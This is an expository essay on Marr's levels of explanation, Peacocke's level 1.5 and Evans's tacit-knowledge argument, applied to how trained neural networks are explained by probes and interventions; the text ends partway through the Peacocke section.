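# Marr's three levels of explanation, Peacocke's level 1.5, and the explanation of trained AI systems

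## Functions, algorithms and trained networks

In the 1970s the neuroscientist David Marr argued that a full explanation of an information-processing system, such as a brain or a computer, has three levels, covering what the system computes and why, by what steps, and in what physical medium. In the 1980s the philosopher Christopher Peacocke added a "level 1.5" for the information the steps draw on. One of Marr's examples was a cash register, whose steps an engineer had designed. Today's best-known AI systems are neural networks, which turn an input into an output by steps that a training procedure produced and no engineer designed. Simple addition is enough to introduce most of the concepts needed to ask how far the older scheme applies to such systems.

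### One function, several algorithms

To add 27 and 15, someone who learned column addition at school adds 7 and 5 to get 12, writes down the 2, carries the 1, and then adds 2, 1 and the carried 1 to get 4, which gives 42. A small child may instead start at 27 and count up fifteen times to 42. The two procedures return the same sum for any two whole numbers. A printed table of sums for numbers from 0 to 99 would also return the same sums within that range. It would need ten thousand entries, and the person using it would do no adding.

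Suppose somebody writes down every possible pair of numbers with its sum, and leaves out how anyone got from the pair to the sum. The result is addition as a *function in extension*: a function taken only as its list of input-output pairs. The logician Alonzo Church, in *The Calculi of Lambda-Conversion* (1941), set this against a function "in intension", meaning the procedure that leads from input to output. The word "function" on its own is ambiguous between the two. Set theorists normally mean the list, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* (2012) explains, while Church's own notation treats functions as rules. A post on the linguistics blog Faculty of Language, *‘I’ before ‘E’* (2012), gives a neat pair of formulas:

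F(x) = |x − 1| and F(x) = +√(x² − 2x + 1)

The two formulas return the same value for every integer x. A person working out the left-hand formula subtracts one and drops any minus sign, but the other formula requires squaring, multiplying and taking a root. The formal test for sameness in extension ignores these steps. In the notation of *OEIS-Equiv* (2026), a benchmark on proving programs equivalent, f and g are the same in extension if and only if f(x) = g(x) for all x.

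An *algorithm* specifies the steps for computing a function, including which operation comes first, how its result is used, and when to stop. Column addition and counting up are different algorithms for the same function. *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) points out that for any algorithm, infinitely many others give the same output for every input, which makes matching outputs the weakest kind of equivalence between algorithms.

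Algorithms that compute the same function can differ in speed and in the mistakes they produce. Adding 4,000 to 27 takes four thousand steps by counting but only a handful by columns. A child who skips a number while counting ends up one out, whereas forgetting a carry puts the answer out by ten or a hundred. Speed and errors therefore provide evidence about the algorithm that correct answers alone do not. Marr used this kind of evidence in his work on human vision, reasoning that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits.

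An algorithm also needs a *representation* to work on. Marr defines a representation as a formal system for making certain information explicit, together with a specification of how the system does so. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Arabic numerals make it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten but hard to see whether it is a power of two, and binary does the reverse. The representation also limits the choice of algorithm. Addition by counting up works with pebbles, but carrying requires columns that are each worth a fixed multiple of the next, which Roman numerals lack.

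It is less clear when two descriptions amount to the same algorithm. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, uses Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers as an example. One textbook version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger. Another uses the remainder after division but leaves open how to find it. Any program that carries out the first version also carries out the second, but the reverse is not true, because a program can find a remainder without repeated subtraction. Seiller concludes that the versions are neither identical nor wholly separate, and treats an algorithm as a partial specification, which settles some steps and leaves others open. If that is right, the question of which algorithm a system uses has no definite answer until someone specifies how much detail the answer should contain.

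### How training sets the weights

A neural network consists of many simple *units*, usually in layers. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each one by a *weight*, and adds up the products. In most networks it then applies a fixed rule to the total, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The result is the unit's *activation*, which becomes an input to units in the next layer. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with the input.

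The smallest adding network is a single unit with two inputs and a weight of 1 on each. An engineer could type those weights in. To train the unit instead, the engineer starts with arbitrary weights, say 0.5 and 0.5, and picks a *training objective*, the score that training is meant to improve. A sensible objective here is to minimize the gap between the output and the true sum. Given 3 and 4, the unit at first returns 3.5 instead of 7. The training procedure calculates, for each weight, which direction of change would shrink the error and how steeply, then moves the weight slightly in that direction. One adjustment might take the weights to 0.605 and 0.64, which raises the output to about 4.4. After enough adjustments on enough different pairs, both weights come very close to 1.

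The result depends on the variety of pairs. If the engineer trained only on 3 and 4, the same procedure would settle at weights of about 0.92 and 1.06, which give a perfect answer for 3 and 4 but give 10.26 instead of 11 for 10 and 1. The objective scores answers, so any weights that produce good answers on the training data are good enough.

The same thing happens in networks that people want to use. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) describes an image classifier that correctly labelled photographs of horses. Lapuschkin and colleagues found in 2019 that it did so by detecting a watermark that every horse picture in the training set happened to carry. The test pictures came from the same collection, so the test score did not reveal this.

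Most large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use a type of network called a *transformer*. A transformer receives text as *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and its basic training objective is to predict the next token accurately. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in", a good model assigns a high probability to "Paris". Repeating the prediction, one token at a time, produces whole essays. A transformer has a running list of numbers for each token, and a stack of layers adds to the numbers in these lists. Attention layers bring in information from other tokens, and layers of the plainer kind described above transform the numbers at each token separately.

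### What the makers choose

A programmer who writes an addition program decides whether it will add by carrying digits or by counting, and a colleague can find that decision in the source code. According to Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, the developers of a trained network choose its architecture (what kind of network it is, with what adjustable parts), its learning algorithm, and the environment or data from which it learns. They do not usually choose the values of the weights, so they "do not wholly determine" how the network solves its problem. Zednik counts this as a strength as well as a drawback, because training can find subtle solutions that people would probably have missed.

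The companies that build these systems describe their position in much the same way. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that its Claude models learn their strategies in training, and that these "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey of research on the insides of neural networks by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), says that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn.

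Engineers know a trained network's algorithm at one level of detail, because they wrote the code that multiplies activations by weights and could print out every multiplication. But depending on the weights, the same code could add numbers by something like carrying digits or by something like looking up sums in a table. Nobody chose the algorithm at the level of detail where these methods differ.

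In Python, a piece of text that opens with a single quotation mark must close with a single one, and likewise for double marks. A programmer would write a rule to store the opening mark and repeat it at the end, and so would know the algorithm from the start. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (OpenAI, 2025) describes language models that learned the task through training, so the researchers had to discover the algorithm by taking a model apart. To make this easier, they trained the models with the requirement that most weights be zero. They then cut a model down to the smallest part that could still do the task, and found a handful of connections that register the type of the opening mark and copy it to the end of the text.

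### Probes and interventions

A trained network's outputs alone are a poor guide to the steps that produce them. Budding imagines a network that can tell cats from dogs. Its answers may fit equally well the rule that cats have pointed ears and the rule that cats have slitted pupils. A picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would help to separate the rules, but the rule that fit better would still only describe the network's answers. To find what produces those answers inside the network, researchers have to work with its activations and weights.

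A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to predict a chosen property from a network's activations. They might run a language model on thousands of sentences, record the activations at each word, label each word as a noun or not, and train the probe to predict the labels. If the probe also does well on new sentences, the activations contain information about which words are nouns. An *intervention* is a deliberate change to activations or weights. Researchers alter one thing, let the rest of the network run as usual, and see how this affects the output.

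Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, built a tiny network in which probes recover information from units that don't affect the output. The network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and has three units between input and output. The first unit computes x + y, the second computes the whole sum, and the third repeats z. A probe on the first unit recovers x + y perfectly, and one on the third recovers z perfectly. But the output has a weight of zero on both of those units and copies the second. Someone who saw only the probe results might wrongly conclude that the network adds as a person might, getting x + y first and then adding z.

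An intervention exposes the mistake. With inputs 1, 2 and 3, the network outputs 6. Changing the first unit's activation from 3 to 9, its value for the inputs 4, 5 and 6, would raise the output to 9 + 3 = 12 if the network were using x + y, but the output stays at 6. Replacing the middle unit's activation with its value for 4, 5 and 6 raises the output to 15.

A probe is a separate model that predicts a property from a network's activations, and its accuracy depends only on the activations it receives. Researchers could delete every later layer without changing that accuracy, so they cannot infer from it whether the later layers use the information. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, observes that early work with probes largely assumed that later layers do use it. An elaborate probe may also compute the property itself from loosely related information. Researchers can check for this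 by training the probe on randomly assigned labels too. If it does nearly as well on those, its score on the real labels means little.

Barez and colleagues describe a way to turn a probe into an intervention. For a yes-or-no property, a simple probe reads the activations h along a single direction w. Researchers can remove whatever lies along that direction,

h′ = h − (h·w / w·w) w,

and let the network carry on with h′ in place of h. If its performance drops substantially, the information that they removed was contributing.

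If performance does not drop after the removal, we can conclude much less. The network may contain the same information in another form, or reach the same answer by a different route. The removal may also have been incomplete, and a clumsy removal can itself lower performance by damaging other information. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in a model named Chameleon-7B, a probe found information and an intervention along a single direction worked. In the part of another model, BAGEL, that handles understanding, a probe was also informative, but no intervention had the selective spatial effect the researchers sought, even when they removed a larger set of directions. They interpret this as a sign that the information was entangled with the model's general abilities, not that it was missing. A well-aimed intervention can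 therefore show that a network uses some piece of information, but the lack of an effect does not show that the information is unused.

Much of what a cash register does can be explained by its designer's choices. It adds because a shop needs totals, and it carries digits because an engineer decided that it should. With a trained network, people chose the objective and can read every weight exactly, but training produced the steps in between through millions of small adjustments, without anyone planning those steps. Which kinds of explanation still work when nobody chose the algorithm?

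## Marr's three levels, 1976–1991

Marr developed his levels to explain human vision, which no engineer designed either. For a time he and many others hoped recordings from nerve cells would be enough to explain vision.

### Reading vision off single cells

By the 1950s physiologists could record the electrical signals of one nerve cell at a time. In 1953 Horace Barlow described a type of cell in the frog's retina that fires most vigorously when a small black disc moves quickly back and forth. Frogs often turn towards such a disc, jump and snap at it, so the cells looked like "bug detectors", and much of the machinery for catching flies seemed to be in the eye. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel later found cells in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys that respond to edges and bars at particular angles. Charles Gross and colleagues found cells deeper in the visual system that respond to hands.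 In 1972 Barlow proposed as a "dogma" that an account of what makes each cell fire, and how it influences other cells, is "a complete enough description for functional understanding of the nervous system".

Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of *Vision*, recalled sharing the excitement. His own 1969 theory treated the cerebellum, a brain region involved in movement, as a memory for motor skills, with 15 million cells that could each learn more than 200 patterns. But he came to think that the theory explained little about movement even if it was correct. Someone programming a mechanical arm could learn from it that the arm needs a large, simple memory, but not why, or what to store there. He had the same complaint about the recordings. If physiologists found a cell that fired only at the sight of one's grandmother, they would know that the cell existed,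 but not how to build one from other cells. Gross's discovery had not enabled anyone to program a hand detector.

In 1973 Marr moved to the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at MIT, where researchers were finding it much harder than they had expected to program computers to see. Even edges were hard to detect, because textured surfaces produce many spurious ones and a real edge often fades out partway along. In a foreword to a later edition of Marr's *Vision* (1982), his former student Shimon Ullman writes that this work changed how the group understood Hubel and Wiesel's results, since the cells people had been calling edge detectors could not reliably detect edges on their own.

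The first statement of the levels came out of conversations in the spring of 1976 between Marr and Tomaso Poggio, who had been studying the visual system of the fly. Poggio (2012) recalls in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised* that he and Werner Reichardt had already distinguished cells and circuits, algorithms, and the behaviour of the whole animal, and that Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation. This made the top level an analysis of the problem the animal solves rather than a description of what the animal does.

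Marr's scheme originally had four levels. Marr and Poggio (1976), in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, called them "nearly independent". Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, listed them from the bottom up as components (such as transistors and neurons), mechanisms (such as adders and memories), algorithms, and the theory of the whole computation. By *Vision*, he was treating components and mechanisms as one level, which left three.

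### The cash register

Marr attached questions to each level. At the computational level, we ask what the goal of the computation is, why the computation suits that goal, and what the logic of the strategy for carrying it out is. At the algorithmic level, we ask how a system can carry out the computation, in particular how it represents the input and output and what algorithm turns one into the other. At the implementational level, we ask, "How can the representation and algorithm be realized physically?"

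What a cash register does is addition, so an explanation starts with the theory of addition, which is the same in any numeral system. Marr also wanted to know why the register adds prices and doesn't, for instance, multiply them. His answer is that addition has the properties that shoppers expect of a bill:

| What shoppers expect | Property of addition |
|---|---|
| Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing along with something costs the same as the something | a + 0 = a |
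| The order in which the cashier takes the goods makes no difference | a + b = b + a |
| Sorting the goods into two piles and paying for each makes no difference | (a + b) + c = a + (b + c) |
| Buying an item and returning it for a refund costs nothing | a + (−a) = 0 |

Multiplication fails the condition in the first row, because one free item would reduce the whole bill to zero. Marr says it is a theorem that the four conditions define addition, so addition is the right function for the register to compute.

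Strictly speaking, they don't define it. Consider a register that combined two prices by the rule

x ∘ y = ∛(x³ + y³)

It would charge about $4.50 for a $3 item and a $4 item, yet it meets all four conditions. To rule it out, Marr needs a further condition, such as that an item adds the same amount to the bill whatever else is in the basket. An item adds its own price to an empty basket's bill, so it must add its own price to every bill, and only addition does that. The mistake is easy to fix and leaves Marr's method intact, but it shows that a list of constraints can look complete and still allow several functions, even in a case this simple.

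The computational level differs from a function in extension because it also includes the reason for computing that function. A complete list of prices and totals would specify what a cash register computes, but not why.

The second level covers the choice of numerals and of a procedure such as carrying. Electronic circuits work most naturally in binary, but people type in prices and read totals in decimal. An engineer can get the same sums either by having the machine convert to binary, add, and convert back, or by accepting less efficient circuits that work in decimal throughout. Marr observed that pocket calculators and business computers mostly worked in decimal, while general-purpose computers converted to binary.

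The third level is the machinery that runs the algorithm. McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, suggests that a decimal digit could be realized as either the position of a metal wheel with ten notches or a pattern of electrical states in a digital circuit. A child with a pencil may be using the same carrying algorithm as the register. Another of Marr's examples was a tic-tac-toe machine that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a children's construction set. It used the same unbeatable algorithm that many people had programmed on ordinary computers.

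### One transform, several algorithms

Marr's other stock example was the Fourier transform, which takes a signal, such as the sound of a chord, and works out how much of each frequency it contains. For a signal of N samples, x₀ to x_(N−1), the component at frequency k is

X_k = Σ x_n e^(−2πikn/N), summing over n from 0 to N − 1.

The exponential is a compact way of writing a wave that completes k cycles over the length of the signal, so the formula measures how well the signal matches that wave.

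Following the formula directly takes a computer about a million multiplications for 1,024 samples. The Fast Fourier Transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, splits the samples into odd- and even-numbered ones, transforms each half separately and combines the results. It applies the same procedure to each half, and to each smaller part in turn, which reduces the work to around ten thousand steps. Optical methods use a laser and photographic plates to handle all parts of the signal at once. Marr thought the choice between the digital and optical methods depended on whether someone had fast digital memory, adders and multipliers or a laser and plates.

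Whether a process runs serially (one step after another) or in parallel is a feature of its algorithm, not of the function it computes. Marr used this distinction against a popular argument that the brain cannot be like a computer because the brain works in parallel. A serial machine can run any parallel program by taking the steps in turn.

Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also argued that once somebody has found the right computational theory of a problem, nobody needs to work it out again, although people can keep inventing algorithms for it indefinitely. For example, he thought the faster Fourier algorithm that Shmuel Winograd published in 1976 added nothing new to our understanding of the nature of Fourier analysis.

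### How facts about surfaces select a function

The reasons a cash register computes one function and not another come from the customs of shops. Marr looked for the equivalent reasons for vision in the physical world. His best-developed example is stereo vision.

Our two eyes see a scene from slightly different positions, so an object's image falls in a slightly different place in each eye. This difference, called *disparity*, depends on how far away the object is, and the brain uses it to judge depth. But to measure the disparity of a mark on a surface, the brain must first find the same mark in both images. Bela Julesz showed how hard this is with pairs of random-dot pictures that are identical except that a square patch in the middle of one is shifted sideways. Each picture looks like noise on its own, but when each eye sees one of them, the square appears to float in front of the background.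 The pictures contain no recognizable objects to guide the matching, and any dot in the left picture could match many dots in the right.

Even with only four dots in each image, there are sixteen possible pairs and more than one way to match all the dots. In one solution the dots sit side by side at about the same distance from the viewer, while in another they recede in a line. People see the first, although the images don't rule out the second.

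In *Cooperative Computation of Stereo Disparity*, Marr and Poggio (1976) derived the missing rules from two facts about matter. A point on a surface is in only one place at a time, so each item in an image gets at most one disparity (the rule of *uniqueness*). Matter also forms cohesive objects, whose surfaces are generally smooth compared with their distance from the viewer, so disparity varies smoothly almost everywhere and jumps only at object boundaries (the rule of *continuity*).

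The rules hold only for items that correspond to definite places on a surface, such as edges and marks. They do not hold for raw brightness, because the light at a single point of the image may come from more than one surface, such as a goldfish and the glass of its bowl.

Marr added a rule of *compatibility*, that two items can match only if the same physical mark could have produced both, and then argued that the three rules together are enough to pick out the correct matches. He took the simple case of a white surface with black dots covering a fraction v of the positions. When the two images are lined up at the correct disparity, every dot on the left matches one on the right, so the density of matches is v. At a wrong disparity, dots match only by coincidence, and the density is v × v. With v at 5%, a patch of 10,000 positions would have about 500 matches at the correct disparity and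 about 25 at a wrong one. The correct solution is therefore easy to identify, as long as depth changes slowly enough for such patches to be reasonably large.

This argument and the facts about surfaces that support it are what Marr meant by a computational theory of stereo vision. The theory gives the function (the matching that obeys the rules) and a reason to expect that function to produce true depths in a world like ours. The same function would be a poor choice in a world of drifting smoke or glitter, where depth changed abruptly from point to point.

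Marr and Poggio's first algorithm for the task was a network with one unit for every possible match. A unit is at 1 if the network currently accepts the match and at 0 if not, and at the start every possible match counts as accepted. The network then updates all the units repeatedly:

new state = σ(S − εO + initial state)

S is the number of accepted matches nearby at the same disparity, which support the unit under the continuity rule. O is the number of accepted matches that compete with it along the line of sight from either eye, since the uniqueness rule allows only one of them. The constant ε sets the strength of the competition, and σ returns 1 if the total passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. In one demonstration, with dots on half the positions, the network settled on the hidden shape after 14 rounds. Experiments on human perception later persuaded Marr and Poggio that the brain does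 not work this way, and in 1979 they proposed a different algorithm but kept the computational theory.

Marr was scathing about earlier stereo networks, whose designers had gone straight to the mechanism. In Dev's 1975 network, matches compete if they lie in the same direction from the viewer as a whole, rather than along the line of sight from each eye. This in effect assumes that a person looking in any direction sees only one surface, but someone looking into a shallow lake sees both the surface of the water and the bottom. Marr was judging rival networks by his own theory, and his uniqueness rule also has exceptions, such as when two marks line up for one eye while the other sees them separately. The lake is still a fair counterexample to Dev's assumption. Anyone who had written down that assumption as a claim about the world could have found the mistake without building anything.

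### How independent the levels are

Marr described the levels as "coupled, but only loosely". The problem determines what a system should compute, and the algorithm depends on both the problem and the hardware. Wires in a brain can grow in three dimensions, and a neuron has far more connections than a component on a chip, so we should expect brains to favour parallel algorithms. But a wide choice remains at each level.

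Some phenomena therefore need explaining at only one or two of the levels. The physical mechanisms of the eye mostly explain the afterimage that follows a bright light. Similarly, a suitable mixture of three primary colours can match any colour mainly because we have three types of cone cell. The Necker cube is a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations. The brain presumably contains a network with two stable states, but few people would be satisfied with an explanation that described only that network and left out the drawing's two equally plausible three-dimensional interpretations.

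Marr put the computational level first because he thought that the computations behind perception depend more on the problem than on the hardware. He also thought that starting there was the quickest way to find the algorithm. He gave the example of a biologist who tries to understand flight by studying only feathers, whose structure makes sense only to someone who knows some aerodynamics. Similarly, a physiologist can trace the wiring that makes certain cells in the retina respond in opposite ways to light in a round patch and light around it. The wiring explains how the cells behave, but we need some of the mathematics of finding edges to see why the arrangement is useful. According to Marr, the cells compute roughly ∇²G ∗ I: they blur the image I with a bell-shaped filter G and then take a second derivative. The result passes through zero where brightness changes sharply, which is often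 at the edge of an object. Engineers at Hughes Research Laboratories built a silicon chip that does the same computation, and it is useful there for the same reason.

*In Defense of the Approach*, the imaginary conversation towards the end of *Vision*, contains a more cautious answer. Asked whether the levels are really independent, Marr replies "Not really", although he maintains that the computational theory is largely independent of the other two levels. His imaginary critic objects that there might be two possible theories of a task, and that the brain might use the worse one because the better one is hard for neurons to carry out. Marr concedes that this has probably happened already. Berthold Horn had worked out equations for recovering an object's shape from its shading, and a computer could solve them in simple cases. But people are bad at judging shape from shading, and Marr suspected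 that the brain uses a "poor man's version" based on crude assumptions. He still thought Horn's work worthwhile as background for finding out what the crude version is.

Marr's concession that hardware can affect which function a system computes matters more than his tone suggests, because it means that an analysis of the task shows only which function would be good to compute. Showing that the system computes that function takes further evidence. The problems of stereo vision and shape from shading both have a clear physical basis, but by Marr's own account the analysis fits human vision well for stereo and badly for shading.

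Poggio later regretted emphasizing the levels' independence. He and Reichardt had wanted people to study the nervous system at all levels at once, and he thought this aim had almost disappeared from the version he wrote with Marr. He also proposed adding learning and evolution as new levels above computation. Keith Nishihara, another of Marr's collaborators, replied that learning has its own computational theory, algorithms and mechanisms, so it would be a second thing to explain at the same three levels.

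### When there may be no simple theory

Stereo vision suited Marr's method because two facts about surfaces do much to solve it. Marr admitted in 1977 that the method might not suit other problems as well. He said that a problem has a *Type 1 theory* when one can state what to compute and why, separately from any algorithm. His model was Noam Chomsky's theory of English syntax. A problem has a *Type 2 theory* when a system solves it through many processes acting at once, "whose interaction is its own simplest description".

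Marr's example of a likely Type 2 case was protein folding. A protein is a long chain that folds into a particular shape under the influence of many forces. Only a few of them matter at any moment, but those few are decisive, and they differ from one moment to the next. A simplified theory has to leave out some of the forces, so it will go wrong if most of them are crucial at some stage. The most promising work at the time simulated the chain in detail until it settled.

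A Type 2 problem still has an answer at the computational level. In protein folding, there is a function from chains to shapes, and we can say why it matters to a cell that a protein ends up in the right shape. But there may be no short account of why a given chain produces a given shape, one that would let us work out the shape without following the process. Marr also thought the difference between Type 1 and Type 2 problems was one of degree, with a range of cases in between.

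In practice, nobody can be sure which kind of problem they have. Finding a Type 1 theory settles the question, but failing to find one does not. A large program that works might be the best explanation available, or there might be a simple theory that its programmers missed because they buried the important decisions among hundreds of minor ones needed to get the program running. Since the only possible merit of a Type 2 theory may be that it works, Marr saw little value in one that performed badly, and he advised people to choose problems that probably had Type 1 solutions.

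Marr also saw the opposite danger, that an elegant theory might predict behaviour well but misdescribe the processes behind it. Julesz had proposed that people can tell two textures apart at a glance only when the textures differ in certain simple statistics of brightness, taken over single points or pairs of points. This theory predicted many results correctly, but Julesz himself found textures that differ in these statistics and still look the same. Marr instead proposed a set of rather messy processes that group marks in the image, with seemingly arbitrary preferences for vertical and horizontal arrangements. If he was right, Julesz's theory approximated the behaviour of these processes well without describing the processes accurately. Marr wondered whether grammar might be similar, with Chomsky's rules approximating a collection of processes that are "all the theory that there is".

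### Levels of what?

Allen Newell and Zenon Pylyshyn also proposed levels of explanation. In 1982 Newell, one of the founders of AI research, described a "knowledge level" above the level of a computer's symbols, where an observer predicts what a system will do from its goals and knowledge, assuming it acts rationally. In 1984 Pylyshyn proposed three levels, which he called semantic, symbolic and biological. Explanations at the semantic level refer to things outside the system, such as numbers, while those at the symbolic level refer only to the symbols that stand for these things.

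McClamrock thought that Marr and Pylyshyn had both conflated two ways of changing a description. One is a change of grain, in which we break a process down into smaller parts. The other is a change of context, in which we stop describing a part by its role in a larger system and describe only its local properties. For example, a valve in a carburettor is a choke if it is above the fuel jets and a throttle if it is below them. If we stop calling it a choke and call it just a valve, we change the context but not the grain, because we haven't broken it into smaller parts.

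Marr's step from the first level to the second involves two changes. When we go from saying that a cash register adds prices to saying that it carries digits, we break addition into smaller operations and switch from talking about prices to talking about numerals. McClamrock argues that these changes can occur separately, and that we can break operations into smaller ones any number of times. For example, a computer may be running an accounting program written in Lisp, which runs as machine instructions, which run on logic gates. If Marr meant that the brain has exactly three layers of this sort, he was making a bold empirical claim without evidence.

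McClamrock's remedy was to keep Marr's distinctions as three kinds of question, which we can ask at any degree of detail. We can ask what the parts are and how they interact, what they contribute to the larger system, and how the system carries out the operations we have been treating as basic. Column addition, for instance, treats adding two digits as a basic operation, but we can ask about that operation too. It supplies the digit sums that the column procedure needs. A machine might carry it out by looking up the answer in a table or by turning a wheel one notch at a time, and the wheel might be brass or plastic. On this view, the answer to a question about implementation need not be physical, since one program can run on top of another.

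Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, agree that Marr's levels are not layers of organization, but deny that he meant them to be. They read the levels as three analyses of the same mechanism, each of which supplies something the others leave out. On that reading, McClamrock's objection counts against the word "level" and against people who took it literally, but does not undermine most of Marr's practice.

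Their harder task is to show that the computational level explains anything. Several philosophers have argued that it only states what needs explaining, and that the explanation comes from the algorithm and the hardware. Bechtel and Shagrir reply that these readings neglect the "why" half, for which we have to look outside the mechanism to its environment. They use the example of a group of cells in the brainstem that helps to control eye movements. The cells receive signals for how fast the eye should move and produce signals for where it should be. In mathematical terms they integrate, which means adding up velocity over time:

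position at time t = starting position + ∫ velocity dt

A full description of the neurons could show how they integrate, but not why integrating gets the eye to the right place when multiplying or factorizing would not. Integrating works because a moving object's position is related to its velocity by integration, and a system that integrates mirrors that relation. Bechtel and Shagrir believe Marr's theories of vision rely on the same kind of mirroring, although they acknowledge that he never said so. Whether or not their reading of Marr is right, the example is a good reason to count the relation between position and velocity as part of the explanation.

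They defend the algorithmic level by pointing to patterns of organization that work the same way in very different materials. If each of two parts suppresses the other, the pair can act as a switch that needs a strong input to turn on and then stays on until the input drops well below that strength. Biologists have found this arrangement in the control of genes. Someone who knew every molecule in one such switch, but had not noticed the pattern, would have to analyze the next switch from scratch.

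Bechtel and Shagrir also argue that findings at each level limit the options at the others. Knowing what information the environment provides narrows down the possible algorithms, and knowing what neurons can do narrows them down further. Signs that the brain seems to use a particular algorithm can also lead researchers to look for features of the environment they had overlooked. Bechtel and Shagrir think Marr was too confident that the relevant facts about the environment would be obvious. Researchers knew the relation between speed and position long before anyone recorded from the brainstem, but they have no such relation to start from for many of the brain's other tasks.

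## Peacocke's level 1.5, 1981–1989

Language is one of the tasks for which researchers had no such relation to start from. *Linguistics from a Marrian perspective 2* (2016), another post on the blog Faculty of Language, points out that Marr could borrow arithmetic for the cash register and optics for vision, but linguists have to build their theory of the task from scratch. Their usual evidence is speakers' judgements about sentences, and different sets of rules can fit the same judgements. The philosopher W. V. Quine asked what it could mean to say that a speaker follows one of these sets rather than another. He argued that if it means anything, the difference must show up in how the speaker is disposed to behave in observable circumstances.

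### A language with a hundred sentences

In *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), the philosopher Gareth Evans took up this challenge using a language small enough to write out in full. It has ten names, a to j, and ten predicates, F to O. Every sentence combines one predicate with one name, so there are 100 sentences. The name a stands for John and the predicate F applies to bald things, so Fa is true if and only if John is bald.

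Suppose that Ann and Ben both understand all hundred sentences. Ann learned them from a phrase book and has a separate entry for each one, such as "Fa is true if and only if John is bald". Ben has entries for words, plus a rule for combining them:

- a denotes John.
- An object satisfies F if and only if it is bald.
- A sentence that couples a predicate with a name is true if and only if the object that the name denotes satisfies the predicate.

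Ben can work out Ann's entry from his own. Since a denotes John, Fa is true if and only if John satisfies F, and John satisfies F if and only if he is bald. Ann needs 100 entries, while Ben needs 10 + 10 + 1 = 21.

Philosophers call a set of principles like Ann's or Ben's a theory of meaning, and the principles its axioms. Evans was replying to Crispin Wright, who had asked why anyone should prefer a theory that breaks sentences into parts. Evans agreed that someone who only wants to state what each sentence means has no reason to prefer one. If we are describing English in English, we can use the single schema "'…' is true if and only if …" and put the same sentence in both gaps. But Evans thought there was obviously more to say about how adverbs, tenses and pronouns work, so he was confident that Wright's question had an answer.

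Marr's computational level cannot distinguish Ann from Ben if we read it as a function in extension, because the function pairs each sentence with its truth condition, and their hundred pairs are identical. Adding the reason for computing the function doesn't help, since both of them need to know what their neighbours mean. Marr held that the task alone determines the computational theory, and Ann and Ben have the same task.

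The algorithmic level does separate Ann from Ben, but it also separates people who don't differ in the way that they do. Ben might look up the name first, the predicate first, or both at once, and he might keep his entries in any order. A description of his algorithm has to specify all of this. Someone who looked up words in a different order from Ben would have a different algorithm, but would still understand sentences by way of their words. We want a description that fits both Ben and this person but not Ann.

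### Twenty states

Evans answered that Ben's theory describes real states of Ben, one for each word. To know tacitly that a denotes John is to have a disposition that works with any predicate. If Ben also tacitly knows that F applies to bald things, then when he hears Fa he will judge that it is true if and only if John is bald. If he tacitly knows that G applies to happy things, then when he hears Ga he will judge that it is true if and only if John is happy. Evans defined the disposition for each predicate in the same way, with the roles of names and predicates swapped.

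Evans took a disposition to be an underlying state that causes someone's judgements. If it were only a pattern in those judgements, Ann would have all of Ben's dispositions too. Ann has a hundred of these states, one per sentence, while Ben has twenty. Two of Ben's states help to cause his understanding of any given sentence, and each state contributes to his understanding of ten sentences.

Evans called this tacit knowledge but denied that the states were beliefs. *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project* (Wright, 1986) explains why, using the example of a rat that avoids a food because it once made the rat sick. A person who believed the food was poisonous could use that belief in many ways, such as keeping the food away from the children or taking small daily doses to build up resistance. The rat only avoids the food, so its state isn't a belief, though we might casually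 call it one. Ben's state for a is similarly limited, since he uses it only to understand sentences containing a.

In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978), Stephen Stich had drawn much the same line between beliefs and what he called subdoxastic states, which include the earliest stages of perception. He held that people have no conscious access to subdoxastic states and that these states are largely cut off from the inferences that connect beliefs. But he saw no difficulty in saying that such a state has ordinary content, even if the person does not believe that content.

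Wright objected that Evans's twenty states leave one of the 21 axioms in Ben's theory without a corresponding state. That axiom is the combining rule. Ben's theory would be useless without it, but the dispositions for words make it redundant. Wright also objected that Evans's account is circular, because it explains the dispositions for names in terms of those for predicates and vice versa. The circularity is probably harmless, because we can describe all twenty states together, as ten for names and ten for predicates, with one of each involved in every sentence.

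Wright had a more serious objection. We could keep Ann's theory for both speakers and add a biological footnote that a single state of Ben's brain is involved whenever he understands a sentence containing a. The footnote would record the causal structure that Evans cared about without mentioning what a denotes. So why describe the state as knowledge that a denotes John?

### The information an algorithm draws on

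Wright suggested treating speakers as we might treat homing pigeons. To explain how pigeons get home, a theorist could write a program that takes in whatever the bird can sense in an unfamiliar place and works out which way to fly. Nobody would suppose the bird knew the program. Biologists would then have to find out how the bird's body carried out the program, and they might not find a separate state for each line. But Wright admitted that philosophers urgently needed to clarify what it is for a system to "embody" information.

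In the next issue of the same journal, Peacocke (1986), in *Explanation in Computational Psychology*, proposed a level of explanation between Marr's first and second, which he called level 1.5. In a 1989 paper, he wrote that a theory at this level "identifies the information drawn upon by an algorithm" (quoted in Mallory 2024, *Generative Linguistics and the Computational Level*).

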